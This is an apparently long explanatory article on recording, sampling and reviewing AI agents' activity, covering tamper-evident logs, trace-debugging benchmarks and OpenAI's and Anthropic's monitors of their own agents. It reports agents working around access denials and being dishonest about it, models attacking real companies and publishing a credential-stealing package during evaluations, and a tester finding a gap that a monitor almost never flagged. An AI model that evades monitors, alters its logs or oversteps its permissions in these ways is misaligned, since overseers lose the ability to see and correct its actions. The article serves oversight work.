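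A common safeguard is a heartbeat, a small message that a program sends at fixed intervals whether or not it has anything to report. If several in a row fail to arrive, an alarm goes off. The shop averages 69 runs a minute, so a minute with no runs at midday almost certainly means something has broken. But if runs average only three a minute at four in the morning, about one minute in 20 will be empty by chance. The staff can then use the heartbeat to check whether the recorder is still working.

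The heartbeat should travel by the same route as the real telemetry, since otherwise it may arrive even when the telemetry does not. The alarm should run on a separate system, so that one failure can't stop both the heartbeat and the alarm.

Heartbeats don't show whether the rest of the data are complete or correct. Arun (2026), in *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran*, describes a data pipeline at InMarket, an advertising company, that ran for 11 days without an error while its audience counts were 40% wrong. An outside advertising network had renamed a field, so InMarket's software could no longer match its records. No alert fired, and a client whose campaign was doing badly noticed the problem first.

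An expected-volume check would probably have caught the problem on the first day. It compares a count with the usual range for that hour and day of the week. The shop could check its run and refund counts this way, along with the share of spans that contain each important field. Checking that share would detect a renamed field even if the total span count stayed the same.

Small losses can disappear in the ordinary variation from day to day, so the staff also need reconciliation, which means comparing the records from successive stages. Suppose the shop finds these totals for one day:

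| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Customer requests that the website sent to the agent | 100,000 |
| Runs in the trace store | 99,200 |
| Refunds in the payment ledger | 5,000 |
| Successful `issue_refund` spans in the trace store | 4,960 |

A 0.8% drop in the number of runs would rarely trigger an expected-volume alert. But if the ledger records each tool call's identifier, a program can list the 40 refunds that have no span, and staff can check them against the policy and the order database. The program should also look for successful spans with no ledger entry, because these could mean that a customer never received the money.

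The system may not lose traces at random. A crash can interrupt a run halfway through and destroy the spans waiting in memory, so the runs that most need investigation may be the most likely to lose their traces. If the losses were random, the 40 refunds would probably include none of the day's ten forbidden ones.

Numbering can reveal some missing records without a second source to compare against. Claude Code numbers the interactions in each process, so if the trace store contains interactions 4 and 6 but not 5, a record is missing. Numbering can't reveal that the last interaction is missing, because no later number follows it.

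### Who controls the record?

These checks work well against accidents. They assume, as reliability practice generally does, that the monitored program doesn't shape its own record. A web server writes log entries at points that programmers chose, and its job doesn't include editing them later. An agent with broad permissions may be able to change its logs, delete them or stop the program that sends them. It could do so without intending to hide anything, for example by deleting a large folder of old logs to free disk space.

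*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

The most basic safeguard is to collect the records outside the agent's permissions. The agent's software should be able to send new records to another machine but not change or delete existing ones, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the recorder's settings. The principle is older than AI agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which includes controls for dividing duties among different people and for protecting audit records from unauthorised changes.

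Claude Code partly supports this. An administrator can centrally set where its telemetry is sent, and the program then removes conflicting settings from a developer's machine. Anthropic warns that administrators must also lock the settings that turn on each type of telemetry. An eBPF recorder runs outside the agent's process, but it isn't fully independent if the agent has administrator rights on the same machine.

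Another safeguard is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Many systems add a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An outside party can keep a copy of the latest fingerprint so that nobody can rebuild the whole chain unnoticed.

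A hash chain protects what the software recorded, but it can't supply what the software left out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Dai and colleagues tested this limit with aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs they made aider's software omit a model reply from its record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, because the software had computed the hashes from the altered records.

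Finding errors like these requires comparing the agent's record with one that the agent's software doesn't write. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps such a record, so they built one. A proxy server logged every message between the agent's software and the model, and another recorder noted which processes started and which files changed. A program then compared the two records, treating anything found only in the outside record as an omission and anything found only in the agent's record as an addition or a change.

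The comparison caught all 28 false records. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues set the comparison rules before collecting any records. The program found 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These results are strong, but the runs lasted at most seven minutes, in a closed environment where all traffic had to pass through the proxy. A company with many agents and outside services would find it harder to route all its traffic this way.

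Two records can also agree and both be wrong. In another experiment, the agent's software changed failed program tests into passes before the results reached the model or the agent's record. The proxy's log therefore contained the false results too. But the other recorder had logged the test program's exit codes, which revealed all 11 false passes.

The shop's payment ledger is already an outside record of its refunds. Comparing the ledger with the agent's telemetry is most useful if the agent has its own payment credentials. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the company's mail server recorded four. The signature is valid, so the three entries are authentic, but nobody can tell who sent the fourth email because a person may have used the same account.

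Zhao and colleagues also explain why it is much easier to disprove a claim about an agent than to support it. One authenticated forbidden refund disproves the claim that the agent always follows the policy. To support that claim, the shop needs a record that no refund can bypass and evidence that each refund was allowed. The ledger provides the record as long as the agent has no other way to pay customers. The shop has no comparable record of the agent's work in a browser. Even if it sent all the browser's traffic through its own server, it would still need the courier's records to confirm what happened to a courier claim.

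## Can a person or a model find the fault by reading the trace?

Even when a trace is complete and accurate, a person or a monitor model still has to read it to find the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that several explanations may fit the same trace, and that people who blame the last visible error confuse where a failure appeared with what caused it. Researchers have measured how well models find errors by giving them traces in which people had already found them.

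### Finding errors that people have marked

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces in a format based on OpenTelemetry. In 117 of them, agents answered research questions, and in the other 31, an agent tried to fix software bugs. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors, nearly six per trace, and recorded each one's location and category, such as "tool selection error" or "goal deviation". Each trace took one person 30 to 40 minutes.

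The models had to report the span and category of every error. Joint accuracy, the strictest score, is the share of marked errors for which a model got both right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. It found the right span for 55% of the errors in the research traces, but often gave the wrong category. The right span alone can still help an engineer. The score also weights all errors equally, although about 42% of them were formatting mistakes or ignored instructions, many of which had little effect on the result.

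Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues repeated the test with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026). When the model read each trace in a single pass, its joint accuracy was 22% on the research traces and 4% on the software traces. The comparison with the 2025 results is approximate because the team standardised how answers refer to spans, but a better model alone seems to have made little difference.

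A different way of reading helped more. The team's system, SAURON, works like an investigator:

1. It takes one kind of error at a time, or a few related kinds, and searches the trace for relevant passages without loading the whole trace into the model.
2. It writes down specific claims, such as "the account lookup returned $200", each with a pointer to the place in the record that supports it.
3. A separate checker compares each claim with that passage and rejects it if the passage shows $250 or doesn't exist.
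4. SAURON accepts a verdict only if the surviving claims support it.

With the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised joint accuracy to 44% on the research traces and 10% on the software traces. It found the right span for 73% of the errors in the research traces, compared with 55% for the single pass. It cost about $5.70 per trace instead of $2.70, which is still much less than half an hour of an engineer's time.

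### Naming the kind of failure

A shared list of failure types helps staff count what goes wrong and decide who should fix it. The best-known list comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which studied systems in which several agents divide up a task. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the study covered seven such systems and more than 200 tasks, and the people who labelled the traces agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They found 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of each group:

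| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | An agent ignores its instructions or repeats finished steps | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information or ignores what another agent told it | 36.9% |
| Checking and stopping | An agent stops too early, or checks the result badly or not at all | 21.3% |

These shares depend on the systems in the study. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to a different set of runs and put 32.3% of failures in the second group. That group also includes agents whose actions contradict their stated reasoning, which can happen in a system with only one agent.

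*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because some come from how the agents are organised. That still seems right for poorly designed handoffs, but the share of failures caused by ignored instructions has probably fallen as models have improved.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a team start its list from failures in its own traces. The shop might find that of 40 late refunds, 30 came from a misreading of the holiday rule, six from a wrong delivery date and four from customer pressure. It would then know to rewrite the policy first. But staff can make this count only after somebody has worked out what went wrong in each run.

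### Naming the step that caused it

In the $40 refund, the visible error is the payment, but the agent made its mistake one step earlier, when it misapplied the holiday rule. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define such a step precisely. Take a failed run, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, and let the rest of the run continue correctly from there. If the run now succeeds, the error at step *t* was decisive. Where there are several decisive errors, the definition picks the earliest:

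decisive step = the smallest *t* for which the original run fails and the run corrected at *t* succeeds

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. The researchers then asked models to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. They showed a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the most realistic system, which engineers had built by hand, the best accuracy for the step was 8.8%.

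Models have improved since then but still get about half the answers wrong. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 126 of these failures, all from the automatically built systems. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated attempts. The 2025 score for that part of the dataset was 25.5%, and a random guess is right 12% of the time.

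Results are worse on longer and more difficult work. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on seven sets of runs. It counted an answer as correct if the model named the labelled step or one of the three steps before it. Even so, the models averaged 40% to 44%, and 13% to 26% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks.

Some high scores are weak evidence that a model can read a trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failed customer-service runs. In most of them, the agent had given up and passed the customer to a person. No single action had ruined the run, so the labelling convention was to mark the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the trace, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time.

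To find real points of no return, Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run up to every step and checked whether the correct actions from there could still produce the right final database. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) had a step after which recovery was impossible. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Several published methods still clearly beat the rule on other tests, so some of the reported progress is real. Any score for finding the decisive step should be reported with the last-step rule's score for comparison.

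In many failures, no single step in the trace is at fault. If a refund agent gives up before refunding a customer who is owed money, staff may learn more by asking what information or permission it lacked than by searching the trace for a mistake.

### Why long traces are hard

The traces in *TRAIL* averaged about 287,000 tokens for research and 617,000 for software, and the longest had 7.5 million. Some of that text was probably repeated conversation. Three of the eight models couldn't process the software traces. Among traces that the models could process, scores tended to fall as length increased.

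Newer models accept more text, but it is still hard to connect a late symptom to an early mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of a bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong order at the start of a conversation. It then reads the delivery date correctly, applies the right limit and pays the exact price. Every later step is sensible given the wrong order, so a reader who starts at the payment and looks for bad reasoning won't find any.

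*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) measured this difficulty on 1,000 research runs. GPT-5.4 found the first error in 21.5% of the easier runs but only 5% of the harder ones. About half of the passages it flagged in the harder runs contained errors, so it often found later errors but missed the first one.

How well a model finds errors also depends on how it searches the trace. *CodeTracer* (2026) found that models located errors better when software first organised the trace into a tree. GPT-5 stopped searching early and missed some of the steps that contributed to a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 read further and found more of them, but it also wrongly flagged more steps.

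A failed run can also have several plausible causes. For the $40 refund, someone could blame the policy for being unclear, the model for misreading it, the order tool for not stating the type of purchase, or the refund tool for not checking the limit. Changing any of these might have prevented the payment. The definition in Who&When covers only the agent's actions, so under it the fault is the model's misreading, but the easiest fix may be to add a limit check to the refund tool.

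*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, separates these causes by replaying the failed case. It changes the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time, where feasible, and checks which change removes the failure. If it can't isolate one cause, it records several causes or "unknown". Replaying is slower than asking a model to name the cause, but it stops a team from retraining the model to work around a broken tool.

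### Planting faults on purpose

Labels made by people are expensive and sometimes wrong. Researchers can avoid these problems by planting a fault themselves, so that they know what it is before anyone reads the trace. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds both OpenTelemetry spans and faults to an existing system. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool time out, or return a malformed reply. The affected span stays in its usual place in the trace and carries a note about the fault, so engineers can compare the trace with one from a normal run.

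In ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together, delaying one model call by one second lengthened the run by 48 seconds on average, and delaying one message between agents by one second lengthened it by 59 seconds. The test covered 30 tasks with five runs each. The medians were much lower, at 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs raised the averages. A pause doesn't change the text that the next model reads, so some of this extra time may be ordinary variation between runs.

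*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) makes the test harder by removing all notes that show where the fault is before asking for a diagnosis. The data needed to detect a fault may not be enough to find where it began, so *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) produces several versions of the same trace, with different amounts of detail, and tests each one.

Sanayei and colleagues planted behavioural faults as well as technical ones. They made 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent, each with one faulty version and one clean version. The 13 kinds of fault included invented claims, shortcuts that satisfy the grader without doing the work, and actions that appear to succeed but change nothing. All the systems below used GPT-5.6 Sol:

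| System | What it could read | Faults detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The agent's final reply | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | The reply and the full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | The final state of the files and data | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | The final state and the full trace | 74% | 7% |
| SAURON | The trace and the final state, through searches | 97% | 2% |

Access to the trace helped a great deal. But when an action had silently failed to change anything, Autorubric and Gandalf flagged the clean version more often than the faulty one, even with the full trace. SAURON found these cases by comparing the agent's actions with the resulting data.

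SAURON would probably score below 97% on natural errors, because planted faults can leave signs that natural errors don't. For *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues edited real runs so that a step relied on outdated information or lacked a source it needed. A simple program could find one set of edits perfectly, because each edit broke a pattern that every unedited run followed. They therefore did not count scores on those faults as evidence about the methods.

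SAURON cost about $0.21 per run in this test, which would come to $21,000 a day for the shop's 100,000 runs. The shop's runs are shorter, so the real cost would be lower, but the ten forbidden refunds a day would cost only $400 at $40 each. A rule in the refund tool would stop the late refunds much more cheaply.

The shop could plant faults to test whether its staff or a monitor model can find them. Its developers could run a copy of the agent that makes no real payments, with a policy tool that wrongly returns the 60-day limit for every purchase. They could then mix 20 of those traces with 200 ordinary ones for the staff or the model to read. The traces would have to include the text, because otherwise a reader might miss the fault only because the evidence wasn't recorded.

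### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

Some AI companies already use monitor models every day to read their own agents' work. OpenAI described its system in March 2026. It watches coding agents that can reach some internal company systems and can read the documentation and code of the safeguards around them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system had been running for five months and had reviewed tens of millions of runs. The version in use at the time ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

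The monitor reads the entire conversation: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and the agent's replies, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level and alerts investigators. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, was not monitored.

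The highest severity level is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly and consistently pursues goals of its own. No real conversation had reached that level. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million runs, there was at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 runs.

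The system has led to changes. In one case, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction before finding a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but didn't stop. OpenAI says the agents it caught were mostly too eager to finish the task, and that it has seen no evidence of aims beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

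OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with reports that employees made through other channels. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported, along with some that nobody had. This is good evidence that it detects problems obvious enough to bother a user, but it doesn't establish the monitor's recall, because employees also miss problems.

Suppose that 200 runs were bad. In 20 of them the agent did something conspicuous, such as deleting a colleague's files, and employees reported it. The monitor flagged those 20 and 80 other bad runs that nobody had reported. Its recall would still be only 50%, because it missed the other 100 bad runs, which nobody had reported either.

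The comparison would give a fair estimate only if employees were as likely to report a subtle problem as an obvious one. Even then, the estimate would be uncertain if there were few reports. A monitor with 75% recall would catch all of ten randomly chosen cases about 6% of the time.

OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor got a perfect score in a test on agents that tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test was easier than real use in several respects. So the absence of highest-level alerts is encouraging, but it could mean that no such case occurred or that the monitor missed one.

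### Anthropic's offline monitoring

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with the model Claude Mythos Preview, includes more figures on what the company's monitors miss. Anthropic calls its monitoring "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. Two monitors, both using Claude Opus 4.6, read the work of agents that most Anthropic staff use. One reads only what the agent has just written, including its reasoning, while the other also reads the conversation up to that point.

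| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads only new output | Monitor that also reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent programs | All replies with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent takes an action |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of replies with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No further sample | An extra 0.02% |
| Anything the first monitor flags | Already read | All |

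Sampling 25% of exchanges captures more than 25% of actions, because each later exchange includes the earlier conversation. If Anthropic picks exchanges independently, an action followed by nine others has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one sample (1 − 0.75^10). The last action in a run has only a 25% chance, unless the first monitor flags it.

This monitoring excludes reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which the model practises tasks) and most evaluations. Anthropic uses a separate monitor during training and keeps logs of all reinforcement learning runs and most evaluations for later investigation.

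The first monitor flags 1.2% of the traffic it reads, and the second flags 1%. That is far too many flags for people to read, so a further stage removes common false alarms and summarises the rest. For the second monitor, which reads the conversation, this stage discards 95% of the flags. Out of a million exchanges, it would receive 10,000 flags and keep 500. Researchers read about 50 runs a week in all and pass on the serious ones.

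Anthropic tested the monitors on runs that it knew to be bad:

| Test | Monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial reasoning about harmful actions in important work | New output only | 72% |
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour | With conversation | 100% |
| Real internal runs chosen for recklessness or security risk | With conversation | 5 of 7 |
| MonitorBench, a set of 20 difficult cases | With conversation | 87% |
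| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | With conversation | 63% |

The last two rows show how length affects a monitor. Length doesn't always matter this much. On Anthropic's own set of cases, the monitor flagged 87% whether 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.

These figures apply to behaviour that isn't designed to escape notice. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring and found one approach that the monitor almost never flagged. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to use such weaknesses reliably without being told about them. That judgement would need checking again for a more capable model.

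A bad run also has to get through the second stage before a person sees it. Anthropic inserted five bad transcripts into a day's traffic, and the pipeline delivered four to the researchers. With so few cases, the true delivery rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changes the second stage's filters regularly without testing how each change affects recall.

Each stage loses some cases, and the fractions that remain multiply. If the shop had a monitor that flagged 87% of forbidden refunds and a filter that kept 80% of those flags, its staff would see about 70% of the forbidden refunds, or seven of the ten each day. The filter would have discarded some of the other three after the monitor had correctly flagged them.

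Anthropic reports that its agents were dishonest about working around obstacles, or tried to make the workarounds harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (two in a million). Like OpenAI's count of alerts, this figure includes only what the monitoring found. Neither company can properly correct its figure for missed cases without knowing the monitoring's recall on real traffic.

OpenAI's monitoring system covers almost all of its internal coding traffic and sends alerts within half an hour. Anthropic's system reads a smaller share of some traffic, but its published tests give outsiders a better idea of what it misses. At 50 runs a week, Anthropic's researchers would read about 1,100 runs in five months. That is close to OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts, although the companies choose these cases differently.

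Anthropic's pipeline alerted the researchers to several of Mythos Preview's most dangerous actions, and to several cases of dishonesty that nothing else had detected. The monitor also flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, but the pipeline did not pass these on to the researchers. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it prioritized signs of the most serious risks, such as a model undermining safety research.

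## How much of an agent's activity must be kept and reviewed?

A monitor model can flag a bad run only if the system recorded the run and kept the record, and the monitor reads it. Many web services discard most of their traces because engineers can learn nearly everything they want to know from a small random sample. But an agent's discarded trace may have been the only evidence of what went wrong.

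### Why web services discard traces

A search service that answers 20,000 requests a second and keeps a trace of each one would store about 1.7 billion traces a day. Most of those requests succeed quickly and look much alike. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that 1% or fewer of a busy service's traces can often represent the rest very accurately. An engineer who wants to know the typical response time loses little by discarding the other 99%.

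OpenTelemetry advises teams to consider sampling if they produce at least 1,000 traces a second, and suggests they may not need it if they produce only tens of small traces a second. The shop's agent starts about 1.2 runs a second, so by this advice the shop should keep everything, although traces that include the conversation aren't small.

The shop might still discard agent traces without anyone deciding to. OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace by default, but Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* recommends that most applications start with a setting in which the first program in a trace decides at random whether to keep it and the other programs follow that decision. If the shop's website uses this setting to keep 10% of its traces and passes customers' requests to the agent, the agent's spans for those requests will be kept only when the website keeps the trace.

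### Deciding at the start of a run

Uptrace's setting is a form of head sampling, which means deciding at the start of a trace whether to keep it. The software usually turns the random trace identifier into a number and keeps the trace if the number falls below a threshold. Every program that uses the same threshold makes the same decision about a given trace, so the system keeps or discards whole traces. The method adds little overhead because, as Honeycomb explains, the software never creates the spans it isn't going to keep. This also means nobody can review those spans later.

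A head sampler can also use the five fields that OpenTelemetry recommends setting when a span opens: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. At the shop, all five are the same in every run. They can't distinguish a customer who will get a forbidden refund from one who is asking about opening hours, because the agent hasn't done anything when they are set.

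If the shop kept a random 10% of runs, it would keep one of the day's ten forbidden refunds on average, and on about 35% of days it would keep none. Patterns across runs would be even harder to detect. For the customer who collects nine small refunds in an hour, each in a separate run, there is a 39% chance that the shop keeps none of the nine and another 39% chance that it keeps exactly one, which would look like an ordinary refund. It would keep two or more only 23% of the time.

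### Deciding at the end

Tail sampling postpones the decision until all or most of the trace has arrived. OpenTelemetry's tool for this runs in a collector, a program that receives telemetry from other programs and passes it on. pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents how it works:

1. The collector groups incoming spans by trace identifier and holds them in memory, by default for up to 50,000 traces. All the spans of a trace must reach the same collector.
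2. It waits, by default for 30 seconds.
3. It applies rules that the operator has written. A rule can select traces by their duration, by whether they contain an error, by the value of a field, or at random.
4. It keeps the trace if at least one rule selects it and no rule says to drop it.

Operators commonly use these rules to keep slow and failed requests. OpenTelemetry's introduction to tail sampling gives the example of a developer who wants only traces with errors or delays. The forbidden $40 refund took 9.1 seconds and contained no error, so a shop that kept only runs that had errors or lasted longer than ten seconds would delete its trace. Such rules can keep fewer silent failures than random sampling, because a random 10% of runs would include about a tenth of them.

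The 30-second wait causes a different problem for agents that work for hours. In reply to Liubey (2023), a maintainer of the tool explained that it evaluates spans separately if they arrive after the wait, so a trace can be split up. If a coding agent works for three hours and hits an error in the second hour, the collector would discard the early steps because they looked normal, and later keep a group of spans from around the error. An investigator would then see the error without the steps that led to it.

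The collector can store its sampling decisions and apply them to late spans, but this feature is off by default. Turning it on prevents partial traces, but if the collector drops a run after 30 seconds, it will also drop the spans from the next three hours of that run.

A longer wait works better for a company of the shop's size. If the collector held every run for three hours, it would have about 12,500 traces in memory. They would need 650 megabytes at 52 kilobytes each, the size calculated earlier for traces with the full text on every span. Another setting lets the collector decide soon after the outermost span arrives, so a nine-second run needn't wait three hours. But a company that started 1,000 three-hour runs a second would have to hold 10.8 million traces at once.

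Two of the collector's protections against running out of memory can also discard the longest agent runs, whose traces are likely to be both the oldest and the largest. SigNoz, a monitoring company, warns that when the memory is full, the collector drops the oldest traces before applying any rule to them. Operators can also set a maximum trace size, and the collector immediately discards any trace that exceeds it.

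Tail sampling works well when staff can name the action they're worried about. The shop could keep every trace that contains a call to `issue_refund`, about 5,000 a day, including all ten forbidden refunds. It would still lose the run in which the agent promised a refund but never called the tool.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose there are *k* bad runs and the staff review each run with probability *p*. They miss any particular bad run with probability 1 − *p*, and if they choose runs independently, they miss all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore:

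chance of reviewing at least one bad run = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The shop has ten forbidden refunds a day, 70 a week and 300 in 30 days:

| Share of runs reviewed | Runs reviewed a day | Chance within a day | Within a week | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.0% | 6.8% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.6% | 50.5% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 65.1% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At five minutes a run, reading 100 runs takes a full working day. One person reading runs full-time for a month would have about a one-in-four chance of finding a forbidden refund.

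The formula also requires reviewers to recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only a fraction *r* of them (their recall), *p* × *r* replaces *p*. With a recall of 87%, reviewing 10% of runs would find at least one of the day's ten forbidden refunds 60% of the time instead of 65%.

A related calculation applies when the staff find nothing. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance that *n* random runs are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for large *n* is simple:

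95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

If the staff read 1,000 random runs and find no forbidden refunds, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 a day. To lower that upper bound to ten a day, they would have to read 30,000 runs and find none, which would take 2,500 hours.

Reading completions at random soon becomes impractical when the behaviour is very rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, puts unauthorised data transfers at less than 0.0002% of completions, a figure Anthropic got from automated monitoring. To support that figure by random reading, people would have to read 1.5 million completions without finding one transfer.

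Random samples are much better at measuring common problems. If 5% of the agent's answers are unclear, 1,000 random runs will usually give an estimate between 3.6% and 6.4%, which is accurate enough to decide whether to rewrite the agent's instructions.

### The six bad runs in Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

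The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants break into a computer to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told them in its instructions that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

| Model | Bad runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
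|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour | Considered the possibility early on, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated |
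| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-in. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported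 that Irregular was investigating separately.

If Anthropic had reviewed a random share of these runs, it would probably have missed most of what had happened:

| Share reviewed | Runs to review | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 5.9% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 46.9% | 0.34% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98.4% | 23% |
| 90% | 126,905 | Over 99.9% | 81% |

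The last column is much lower because two of the incidents happened in a single run each. A 10% sample has a 34.4% chance of including at least one of the four Opus runs and a 10% chance of including each of the other two runs, so the chance of including all three incidents is 0.344 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.34%. If a 10% review had found anything, it would most likely have been only the Opus incident. Anthropic could then have fixed the clash of names without learning about the malicious package.

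A clean 1% sample would have been weak evidence of safety. If all 1,410 sampled runs were clean, the upper bound on the rate of bad runs would be 0.21%, or about 300 of the 141,006 runs. These calculations assume there were only six bad runs, but the review may have missed some.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) said that before July the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It didn't give the sample size, so outsiders can't calculate how likely the sample was to include one of the six runs. Even a monitor that read one of them might not have flagged it, because attacking a computer was the assigned task.

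Checking every run is easier when the question is narrower. None of these runs should have contacted a computer outside the exercise, so a program could have searched the network logs for any that did. Anthropic agrees that reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, or monitoring the logs in real time, could have revealed the problem sooner. It has since run automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found several more misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in. It has also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal work by its newest agents.

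### Recording, retaining and reviewing

Anthropic could search April's runs in July because it had kept the transcripts, though it had reviewed only some of them at the time. Whether to record a run, how long to keep the record and whether to review it are separate decisions. Head sampling combines them by not recording runs that nobody plans to review.

The cost of keeping and reviewing an agent's activity varies greatly by method. Suppose a monitoring product charges the shop $2 for each gigabyte it receives, and ordinary cloud storage costs $0.025 per gigabyte a month. Suppose also that a monitor model costs $2 per million tokens and reads 5,000 tokens per run, while a human reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends five minutes per run. Other reasonable prices would lead to the same conclusion because the differences are so large.

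| Activity | Amount | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Record every run in the monitoring product, with the text on every span | 5.2 gigabytes a day | $10 |
| Retain one copy of every conversation for six months | 311 gigabytes | $0.26 |
| Have a monitor model review every run | 100,000 runs a day | $1,000 |
| Have a monitor model review only runs with a refund | 5,000 runs a day | $50 |
| Have people review 1% of runs | 1,000 runs a day | $2,500 |
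| Have people review every run | 100,000 runs a day | $250,000 |

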